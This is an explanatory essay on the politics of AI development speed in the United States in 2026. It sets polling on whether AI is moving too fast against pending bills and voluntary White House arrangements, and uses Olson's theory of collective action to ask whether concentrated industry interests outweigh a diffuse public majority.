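# Concentrated benefits and diffuse risks in the politics of AI development speed

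## Who decides how fast AI advances, and the argument to be tested

Private companies largely set the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) development in the United States. A few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, choose how large a model to train, when to train it and when to release it. Governments can speed up or delay those choices, and the politics of AI speed is the contest over which they do.

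In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults across the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Yet Congress has passed no law intended to slow it.

That remained true in early December 2026. The government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. A clause in the same section rules out reading it as authority for any compulsory licence or permit for new models. On 29 September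 six companies signed a one-page White House accord on outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the most advanced development, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

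Bills that would slow AI remain proposals. After Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January in the November midterm elections, they planned a wave of legislation on AI systems and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). On 19 November, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper complained in a letter that "the U.S. Senate is acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). A day later, his colleagues were still debating how best to set up guardrails, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

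The contrast with public opinion concerns federal law. States, counties and towns have their own powers, and a town that halts data-centre building causes some delay, even if the building just moves elsewhere. Congress leaves most existing policy alone most of the time, whatever the public thinks of it, so a gap between opinion and law can open without any lobbying. The lack of a federal law therefore doesn't prove that the companies got their way.

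### What "pace" means as policy

A company developing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, must obtain advanced chips, house them in a data centre, and train the model, which can take months, before releasing it. Public authorities can intervene at each of these steps, but no statute sets an overall speed for AI development.

Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls slow the foreign buyer and take no chips away from American firms, so they affect who leads more than how fast the leader moves. Politicians can therefore favour them for opposite reasons. Trump describes AI as a race that America must win. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland senator who is running to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants stronger export controls and compulsory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, as Giella (2026)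 reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*.

Data centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, so local planning boards, utilities and the state commissions that regulate them have a say in whether and when they are built. A refused permit or a late grid connection means less compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, counts the compute that data centres make available as part of the technology's pace of development, and links the new Congress to a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms. People who block or delay data centres may have no opinion about AI. Hickenlooper's letter mentions families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water, and a farmer who blocks a data centre to protect a well slows AI as surely as a campaigner who blocks one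 out of fear of AI.

Rules on training apply to the models themselves. The plainest example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would ban systems that exceed human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Firms would have to submit plans to the department before building. Hickenlooper suggested that the Senate consider a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance their own abilities without human direction.

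Rules on release let companies train models freely but restrict which ones they may sell. The Sanders-Casar bill would require final approval before any public deployment. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a milder bill, which would impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and give the federal government power to stop unsafe models. Liability can also delay release, because a firm that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test for longer. Van Hollen wants developers to be held responsible for the risks their products create.

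The pace of AI development also depends on which government makes the rules. Federal law can override state law, a power known as preemption, and the Senate draft would use it against state AI laws. A House draft from a bipartisan pair of members would also preempt state laws, barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Whether preemption speeds up or slows down development depends on whether the federal rule is looser or stricter than the state rules it replaces.

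Discussing "the" pace of AI puts policies on a single scale, from a full halt to unrestrained development with public support. This simplification misses that a release check might delay a product by a month while training continues, or that a chip ban might slow one country and speed up another. But a single scale makes it possible to ask whose preferred pace prevails.

### The ideas behind the argument

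Economists call something a public good when its provider cannot exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A street lamp lights the pavement for households that helped pay for it and for those that did not. The pace of AI is a public good in this sense, because nobody can buy a slower or faster pace for private use, and everybody in the country lives with whatever pace it ends up with.

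Public goods encourage free riding, which means leaving others to provide something one will enjoy anyway. Suppose the lift breaks in a block of forty flats and the tenants have to press the landlord to mend it. A tenant who never writes a letter will still be able to use the lift once it is mended. Every tenant can work this out, so perhaps no one will write, even though all forty want the lift mended.

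Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they decide how to vote. If most people in a town resent a new parking charge but choose their mayor because of the schools, the mayor can keep the charge. In *Regulating AI*, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) argues that politicians are likewise free to ignore a preference about AI that will not swing a vote or move the voter to act in some other way. Salience can be high or low whatever the balance of opinion, and observers describe the salience of AI in the 2026 midterms differently. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Smith writes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Both can be right, since voters may care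 a good deal about an issue that candidates seldom lead with.

A shared thermostat illustrates the remaining three ideas. Five people live in a house and prefer the heating at 17, 18, 19, 22 and 24 degrees. The median voter is the one with as many people on one side as on the other, here the person who wants 19. In a vote between 19 and any warmer setting, the three who like it coolest choose 19. If the alternative is cooler, the three who like it warmest choose 19. So when the options lie on one scale, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, a majority vote settles on what the median voter wants.

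A person's stake is how much their welfare changes when policy moves away from what they prefer. Suppose the housemate who wants 24 degrees has a circulation disorder that makes a cold room painful, while the others only have to put on a jumper. Her stake is far larger than theirs, but she still has one vote.

The utilitarian optimum is the setting that maximises the sum of everyone's welfare, with each unit of welfare counting equally, whoever enjoys it. To find it one needs a rule for how discomfort grows. A common choice is that each person loses an amount equal to a stake *s* multiplied by the square of the distance between the actual setting and that person's favourite, *p*. The best setting is then the average of the favourites, each weighted by its owner's stake:

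best setting = (sum of *s* × *p*) ÷ (sum of *s*)

With equal stakes, the best setting is 100 ÷ 5, or 20 degrees. This is one degree above the 19 degrees that wins the vote, because the two people who like warmth are further from the middle than the two who like it cool. If the housemate with the disorder has a stake of 4 and everyone else a stake of 1, the best setting rises to 172 ÷ 8, or 21.5 degrees. The house's total loss is then 64 units, compared with 114 at 19 degrees. A majority vote records only whether each person wants the house warmer or cooler, not how far the setting is from their preferred temperature or how much the difference hurts them.

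### The argument

With these ideas in place, the case that AI policy will favour speed over the wishes of the majority runs as follows.

1. Most people want AI development to go more slowly.
2. The gains from speed are concentrated: they fall on few people and firms, each with much to win. The risks are diffuse: they spread over so many people that each one's share gives little reason to act, even if the total is huge.
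3. Concentrated interests organise better than diffuse ones.
4. Policy follows organised and affluent interests.
5. So AI policy will run faster than the majority wants.

Much of this has a long history outside AI. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of why some groups organise and others do not. Drawing on it, Callander advises anyone predicting a political outcome to look less at polls than at the weight of the groups on either side. He says that weight depends on how many votes a group can deliver, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much it can spend, and whether its supporters live where the electoral system makes their votes count.

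Callander also argues that officials learn what harm a new technology does mainly by watching people use it. As use grows, officials learn more, but the industry also gains employees, money and influence. By the time officials know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to stop it. If that is right, waiting for better evidence favors the industry over its critics.

The conclusion in (5) is a fairly modest comparison between policy and what most people want. It would still hold if Congress passed a demanding licensing law next year, provided that most people wanted something stricter. It also depends on every step of the argument. If the companies that stand to gain from speed disagreed about whether to slow down, or if the people who fear AI organised as well as the companies do, organised interests might govern policy entirely, as in (4), without pushing it towards speed.

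### Whether the majority's pace would be better

The five steps predict a gap between the majority outcome, which is the pace that would win a straight majority vote, and the political outcome, which is the pace that politics produces under the influence of lobbying, campaign money and institutions. They do not establish whether the majority is right. Showing that the gap does harm requires a further claim about where the utilitarian optimum lies. Callander's worry involves such a claim, because he measures industry influence against the regulation that would be best for society, not against what voters tell pollsters.

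The thermostat example shows that the two complaints don't always apply together. If the housemate with the circulation disorder pleads until the others leave the dial at 22, she overturns the vote, but the house as a whole is better off, because 22 is half a degree from the best setting and the vote's result, 19, is two and a half degrees from it. If the housemate who likes 17 gets his way because he keeps the key to the boiler cupboard, he also overturns the vote, but the house as a whole is worse off than it would have been under the vote. The cases differ in whether influence went to the person with the larger stake.

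Under the same rule for losses, the better of two paces is the one nearer the optimum. If politics delivers faster AI than the majority wants, it does better than majority rule when the optimum is on the faster side of the midpoint between the two paces, and worse when it is on the slower side. The optimum might even be slower than the majority's choice, if most people underrate a small chance of an enormous disaster. Or it might be faster than anything politics now allows, if they underrate what new medicines would do for the sick. Politicians who want restraint acknowledge stakes on both sides. Casar, whose bill would pause advanced development, spoke with excitement about medical breakthroughs, and Hickenlooper's letter mentions scientific discoveries alongside war, blackouts and terrorism.

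Some people would object to a gap between the pace of AI the public wants and the pace it gets, even if the gap raised total welfare. Van Hollen demands that the American people, not a handful of technology leaders, decide how AI develops, which is a claim about who has the right to choose. Someone who accepts that claim can hold that the public should have its way on the pace of AI even when it is mistaken.

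## What majorities say about the pace of AI

The argument's first premise, that most people want AI development to go more slowly, treats three attitudes as one. A person may think AI is moving too fast, support a policy that would slow it, or be willing to change their vote over the issue. Someone who lives on a busy street can think the cars go too fast and still oppose speed bumps. Pollsters have measured all three attitudes, and a majority on one doesn't always mean a majority on the others.

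### Judging the speed

A poll with a good sample found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel by probability sampling, meaning it picks people at random instead of taking whoever signs up. The interviews ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, and Labow gives a margin of error of 2.9 points. Another 27% said the pace was "about right", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Majorities in both parties thought the pace was too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so.

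Other pollsters got similar figures earlier in the year. In February, 63% gave the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in an early May poll for The Economist and 65% when it asked again three weeks later.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
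| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

YouGov's two results differ mostly in the last column. In early May the three answers added up to 100%. Three weeks later, 12% of people gave none of them, and "too fast" had fallen six points and "about right" five. Each poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance may explain part of the drop. But it seems that roughly one American in eight has no firm view on the pace of AI and will choose one of the three answers when the pollster offers no other option.

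In most polls, between 60% and 70% of respondents say that AI is moving too fast. The lowest recent figure is half, from a September poll of voters reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026).

In March 2026, 51% of respondents told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was moving faster than they expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% not as fast. The question asked about expectations, not policy, and people who are surprised by the speed of AI may still be pleased with it.

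Opinion outside the United States is more mixed. Gallup reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though people in Western countries report high levels of worry. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of public warnings about AI, suggests that Britain fits the Western pattern. An American majority for slowing AI may therefore not be a world majority, even though people everywhere will live with the pace that American companies set.

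### Supporting a rule, and supporting a slowdown

More people accept slower AI development when they get something they want in return. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules, compared with 88% of Democrats.

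Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind or how much delay they would accept. Someone who wants companies to protect personal data, and thinks this might delay them by a few weeks, would give the same answer as someone who wants all training to stop. The word "maintain" in the question also favours caution slightly, since keeping rules sounds safer than giving them up.

Polling for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the issue, found majority support for much stronger measures. In 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and it has since called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its pollster interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute reports that 73% supported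 "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support several at once. Many must have done so, because about 73% also backed regulating AI like medicines, and three approaches with that much support can't belong to separate groups of people. Some of the views look loosely held. Among people who knew least about what AI can already do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted development. Support for several approaches doesn't show which one a respondent would choose over the others.

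The main evidence against the premise comes from a small survey by two people who work on AI safety. In March 2025, Short and Casper asked 300 working-class adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals for regulating AI (*Public Perspectives on AI Governance*, 2025). A majority supported 17 of them. Support was highest for labeling AI-generated content, at 91%, and lowest for slowing the overall pace of AI development, at 38%.

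That 38% deserves some weight, though less than its contrast with 64% suggests. Even a random sample of 300 has a margin of error of nearly six points, and three Democratic states don't represent the whole country. But Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, so the choice of states should have raised support for a slowdown, if it had any effect. Respondents also supported almost every other proposal, so general hostility to regulation can't explain the result. Opinion may have changed since March 2025, which was before most of the recent jump in what AI can do.

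The most likely reason for the gap is that Short and Casper asked about slowing AI as an aim in itself, whereas the Future of Life Institute tied it to proof of safety and Gallup tied it to rules that people already liked. Many Americans seem willing to accept delay for the sake of a particular protection without wanting delay for its own sake. If so, a legislator's proposal to "slow AI down" would be less popular than a proposal for testing that slowed it by the same amount.

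### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stronger government oversight of AI, has done the most to measure these effects. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. It used online panels that people choose to join, which represent the public less reliably than random recruitment does. It then had respondents choose between pairs of policies.

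Voters preferred compulsory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the institute offered only the ban or no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. The same poll could therefore support a headline that most voters want to ban more powerful AI, or one that only a fifth do.

Opinion on data centres shifted in the same way. Given a choice between a local data centre with no AI rules and a ban on it, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety requirements and help for displaced workers, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose to let it go ahead.

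The institute's sympathies show in how it described the options. It said the standards option would stop people using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI escaping human control, while the no-regulation option would leave users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people will choose the second over the first, so 78% is probably the top of the range. When the institute asked only about federal national-security testing of the most capable models, with no rival policy on offer, 59% supported it and 23% opposed it. That is the lowest figure for support, but still a majority.

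President Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models. Eight days later, in a question close to the choice Washington faces, the institute asked whether review of the most capable models should be voluntary or required. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%. Support was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

Concern about a rival country increases support for faster AI development. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group linked to the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that would let the country develop AI as quickly as possible. When it repeated the question after asking them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, support rose by 14 points to 33%, though half of voters still preferred limits.

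Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a more recent survey, conducted in February among 1,741 registered voters. A majority consistently preferred rules, even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. Change Research works mainly for Democratic candidates and progressive causes, so its wording leans the opposite way from the New Majority Project's, but both found more support for limits than for speed.

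In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, almost the same share that chose safety rules over speed. Gallup's partner in that survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want a large majority for rules that slow AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Most people want both safety and leadership, but when polls make them choose, more tend to choose safety.

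### Whether people would vote on it

When pollsters ask people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, few mention AI. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* in the autumn of 2026, about 1% named the advance of computers or technology, compared with 26% who named the government and 17% who named the cost of living. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities just before the midterms were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

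In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Of these staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres. Their expectations matter whether or not they are right, because politicians respond to how salient they expect an issue to be.

In exit polls, a majority of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and "big majorities" opposed data centres in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

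Part of the conflict comes from how the questions were asked. Gallup's open question records only what comes to mind first, so a voter who thinks first of grocery prices will not mention AI even if she cares about it a lot. Exit pollsters read out an issue and ask whether it was a major factor, and the same voter can say yes to five issues in a row. The exit polls also put data centres together with AI, though many people oppose data centres for reasons other than AI. The safest reading is that data centres were a real factor in the midterms and that the pace of AI development itself was a much smaller one.

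Voters who care about pace also have trouble expressing it. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI cannot use their vote to slow it down. That could change quickly, since 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled AI and the parties are starting to disagree about the danger. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

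Voters' views may also differ from those of adults overall, because older Americans vote more than younger ones. In YouGov's May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. AP-NORC found the opposite in September, with more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Because the polls conflict, it is unclear whether voters favor slowing AI more than adults overall do.

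### What a majority vote would probably choose

One way to estimate the majority outcome is to line up everyone in the AP-NORC poll by the pace they would like, slowest first. The 64% who say "too fast" come first, followed by the 27% who say "about right" and the 8% who say "too slow". The median voter, at the 50% mark, is in the first group, 14 points from its faster end. The median voter therefore wants AI to slow down, but about three-quarters of those who say "too fast" want a pace at least as slow as the median voter does. A majority vote would settle on the median voter's preference, which is a milder slowdown than the typical critic of the pace would like.

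The AI Policy Institute's paired questions suggest what that slowdown might look like. From slowest to fastest, its three policies are a ban on more powerful systems, compulsory standards and no regulation. Standards beat both of the others, so they would win a majority vote among the three. The people in the middle, who prefer standards to either alternative, seem to favour the ban over no regulation by about 42 to 9. This assumes that the 21% who prefer the ban to standards also prefer it to no regulation, and that the 8% who prefer no regulation to standards also prefer it to the ban.

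Voters in late 2026 would probably have chosen compulsory safety testing and government review before companies release their most capable models, which would slow AI somewhat. They would probably have preferred this to a halt in development or a law whose stated purpose was to slow the technology. The evidence that a majority wants something stricter than the present voluntary arrangements is fairly strong, because pollsters with different sympathies have found such a majority across many question wordings.

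It is far less certain how much slower the majority would want AI to move, since none of these pollsters asked people to choose a length of delay. Required review might hold up a release for two weeks or for a year, and either would satisfy someone who told the AI Policy Institute that review should be compulsory. If more than 14 of the 64 percentage points are people who think AI is moving too fast but would oppose any measure to slow it, the median voter prefers the present pace. The 38% that Short and Casper found makes this possible.

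A real vote would also follow a campaign. The New Majority Project moved opinion 14 points towards the fastest development just by asking people to think about China, and companies with much to lose would spend heavily on the same message. Their opponents would have their own warnings, including some from the heads of those companies.

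## Why small groups with large stakes organise and large groups do not

Even when a majority wants stricter rules on AI, someone usually has to spend time and money to get Congress to write them. In the mid-twentieth century, many American political scientists assumed that people with a shared interest would supply both. David Truman, a leading member of that school, held that interest groups arise more or less spontaneously once people feel the same deprivation or frustration, as Walker (1983) recounts in *Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*.

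The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the members of a large group will usually do nothing to get what they all want, even if they agree completely on what it is and how to get it. His argument implies that a poll in which two-thirds of Americans called AI development too fast would not be a reason to expect it to slow down.

### One member's share of the gain

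Olson started from the fact that any goal a group shares is a public good for its members, so each member has a reason to free ride. He thought the history of governments showed how strong that reason is. People love their countries and depend on police and courts, yet no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

Suppose a campaign costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction *F* of that value. The member gains by paying for the entire campaign alone if

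*F* × *V* > *C*

This condition doesn't depend on what the other members gain. Olson expected a campaign if at least one member meets it, and none if nobody comes close, however large *V* is.

In a hypothetical dispute, five AI firms would each gain $2 billion from a policy, and 250 million adults would each gain $200 from the opposite policy. Spending $10 million on lobbying would raise either side's chance of getting its way by two percentage points.

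| | Five firms | 250 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each member from winning | $2 billion | $200 |
| Gain to the whole group from winning | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Value of the campaign to the whole group | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Value of the campaign to one member | $40 million | $4 |
| Cost per member if all share equally | $2 million | 4 cents |

One of the five firms could pay the campaign's full $10 million cost, receive $40 million in expected gains and come out $30 million ahead. As a group, the adults would get $100 of expected gain for each dollar spent, compared with $20 for the firms. But an adult who gives $50 raises the chance of success by one ten-millionth, which is worth two thousandths of a cent to that adult. If everyone gave four cents, everyone would gain about $4, but each person would do slightly better by keeping the four cents while the others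 gave. Mailing each adult a request for the money would also cost more than the four cents it could raise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the political philosopher Russell Hardin showed that this has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had noticed the political result decades before Olson. In a passage quoted in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001), Pareto wrote that if a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one man, that man will fight hard for it and the thousand will resist weakly.

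Even the five firms would spend less than is best for them as a group. Suppose each further $10 million improves the odds by less than the last. A firm paying alone will stop once another $10 million adds less than half a percentage point, because half a point of $2 billion is $10 million. The five together have $10 billion at stake, so they would do best to keep spending until another $10 million added less than a tenth of a point. When one firm pays, the other four benefit for free. If one firm has more at stake than the rest, it will probably pay most of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

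### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by paying the full cost alone. The five firms are such a group, and would still be one if a few more firms joined to share the same $10 billion. With twenty or more equal firms, none would profit from paying alone.

Thirty firms would each gain $6.7 million from the campaign, so at least two would have to split the cost. Olson called this an intermediate group. It has few enough members that the others notice when one stops paying, and they may stop too. A firm that foresees this may keep paying, or it may stop and hope the others continue. Olson therefore thought such a group might or might not pay for a shared campaign.

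In a latent group, like the 250 million adults, nobody notices whether any one person contributes. Olson called such groups latent because they have power they do not use. Their size also makes them expensive to organise, since somebody has to find the members, agree with them on who pays what, and staff an office before any money goes to lobbying.

These definitions depend less on the number of members than on how unequal the members are and how visible each one's contribution is. A group of a thousand can be privileged if one member is much larger than the rest.

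The United States in Olson's day fitted the pattern fairly well. Of the 1,247 organisations in an index of lobbyists for the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures show who organised, but not how much each organisation achieved.

Olson did not think that business as a whole dominated American politics. Thousands of companies with a common interest in lower taxes are a latent group too. The National Association of Manufacturers, which claimed to speak for all of industry, got about half its money from about 5% of its members. In Olson's reading, single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of welfare programmes. An industry does best when no other group is organised on the issue. If Olson was right, AI firms should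 find it easier to shape a technical clause that few others read than to win a national argument over whether to pause AI, which unions, churches and other industries may join.

Companies that compete for customers can still lobby together for a law that relaxes the rules for the whole industry, because one firm's benefit from it doesn't reduce the others'. Firms seeking such a law usually welcome others to join them. But a law can also favour some firms over others. Callander expects the first AI companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach and hold back later entrants. On such standards, the firms would be lobbying against one another.

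### How some large groups organise anyway

Millions of Americans belonged to unions and farm organisations in 1965, so Olson needed to explain why they had joined. His answer was selective incentives, which reward or penalise individuals according to whether they contribute. A union can penalise workers who do not join if it can make membership a condition of the job, and a professional association can reward its members by selling them something useful. Friends can reward those who contribute and shun those who do not, though Olson thought this worked mainly in groups small enough for members to know one another, or in federations of such groups.

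Large lobbies are usually a by-product of organisations that people join for other reasons. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and partly because local medical societies helped defend them against malpractice suits. Their dues also paid for lobbying, which few of them would have funded separately.

The American Farm Bureau Federation is Olson's most telling case, because the incentive to join it weakened while it was succeeding politically. From 1914 the federal government helped to pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods, and many states would send an agent only to counties where farmers had formed an association. Agents gave members priority. The federation had 466,000 members in 1921. An agreement then limited what agents could do for it, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the federation was helping to pass laws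 that farmers liked. Olson concluded that farmers had joined to get the agent's help. Farm incomes were also poor for much of that period, which must have made the dues harder to pay, so the limits on agents probably explain only part of the fall.

People worried about AI who belong to a union or professional body already have a lobby. A nurse pays union dues to get help with pay and disciplinary cases, and the union can spend part of that money lobbying for rules on AI in hospitals. People connected only by their unease about the pace of AI have no such organisation.

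### When larger groups do better

Olson treated each extra unit of effort as being as hard to give as the one before. The economists Esteban and Ray dropped that assumption. In their model, groups compete for a single outcome, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. Each person weighs their own gain against their own effort, as in Olson's theory, but each extra unit is harder to give than the last. Someone might give up television for the first hour of campaigning each week, but sleep for the tenth. A great many people who each give one hour can therefore outdo a few people who each give ten.

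Whether larger groups are likelier to win depends partly on how fast the cost of effort rises. Let α be the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when a person's effort rises by 1%. Esteban and Ray proved that when α is 1 or more, larger groups are likelier to win, even if the prize is a fixed sum that members must divide. When α is lower, larger groups are still likelier to win if enough of the prize is something that every member enjoys in full, like a law.

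Extending their model to the invented dispute, with its unequal stakes, gives the adults' odds of beating the firms:

odds = [(200 ÷ 2 billion) × (250 million ÷ 5)^α]^(1 ÷ (1 + α))

With α at 0, which is Olson's case, the adults' odds of winning are one to ten million. With α at 1, their odds are the square root of 5, or about 2.2 to 1, so they win 69% of the time. The two sides have equal odds when α is about 0.91. The same stakes can therefore favour either side, depending on α, which nobody has measured for lobbying on AI.

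Two of the model's assumptions favour the adults. The first is that everyone has the same cost curve, so each extra dollar is a far greater burden to a firm that spends millions than to a household that gives a few cents. In reality, a company with billions in revenue hardly notices the extra dollar. Esteban and Ray accept that rising costs matter less when rich groups pay in money, and they expect such lobbies to be narrow and small. The second assumption is that the first bit of effort is no burden, so every adult does a little. In practice, a person must first learn that a bill exists and find out whom to write to, and that effort alone may outweigh two thousandths of a cent.

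Olson similarly suggested that people ignore the money or effort an act takes when it falls below some threshold, which is why millions who would never give money to a political party still vote for it, and why some of them stay at home when it rains. If both arguments are right, a large group should do relatively well at easy acts such as voting or signing a petition, and badly at paying for staff who follow a bill through committee. That fits a public that opposes data centres in exit polls but funds few lobbyists.

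Another objection is that lobbying for a law costs about the same whether a thousand people benefit or a hundred million, as Oliver and Marwell (1988) pointed out in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. A larger group is therefore more likely to include someone rich and committed enough to pay for the campaign. If one person in a hundred fits that description, a group of 10 has roughly a 10% chance of including one, a group of 100 has about a 60% chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

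They also showed that a larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose a $125 purchase would benefit everyone and the average member would give $5. If all members would give the same amount, it takes 25 of them. If the amounts vary, it takes the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 but only the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more people at the generous extreme. Hardin had already shown that the number needed falls as members become more varied. So the size of the American public does not by itself prevent a campaign to slow AI, but a few members of that public would have to be willing to pay for it.

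### People who pay without gaining

Olson listed consumers and people who want peace among the groups that lacked a lobby to match their opponents'. Within five years of his book, the United States had a mass movement against the Vietnam War and a growing consumer movement. The civil rights, women's and environmental movements also drew large numbers of people who could have stayed home and still shared in what the others won.

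Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, called Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis". In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), she argued that many people are conditional cooperators, who do their part if enough others do. Laboratory work gives this some support. In the experiments reported in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* (2018), groups of up to 100 people provided a public good as well as small groups did, although one person's contribution made almost no difference in the large groups. *Group Size and Collective Action*, a study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their own forests, found that medium-sized villages did better than small or large ones.

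This is good evidence against a simple rule that smaller groups do better, but weaker evidence about a nation. Villagers can see who turns up for guard duty, and a hundred people in a laboratory face one clear choice set up for them. But conditional cooperators in a country of 250 million adults cannot easily tell whether enough others are contributing.

Moral motives could also lead people to contribute. People may give because they would feel guilty otherwise, or march because they want to be the sort of person who marches. Only those who march get this second, expressive reward, and they get it whether or not the march changes anything. Olson agreed that guilt could work as a selective incentive, since it falls only on those who do not contribute. He left it out of his explanations because nobody can prove why a person acted, and a theory that can always appeal to conscience cannot be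 proved wrong. He conceded that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, which work for people other than their own supporters. Many groups that want to slow AI say that they act for humanity as a whole, so they belong to this class.

Olson seems to have been mistaken on one point about altruists. He held that even a wholly unselfish member of a large group would not contribute, because one person's gift has no perceptible effect, and he compared such a giver to a man fighting a flood with a pail. But in the invented dispute, a $50 gift raises the chance of a $50 billion gain by one ten-millionth, which is worth $5,000 in total. No single person would notice their share of that, but someone who counted everybody's gains equally would see a hundredfold return. This assumes that a small gift has a proportionate effect. If influence comes in steps, most small gifts achieve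 nothing and a few achieve a lot, but the average may be much the same.

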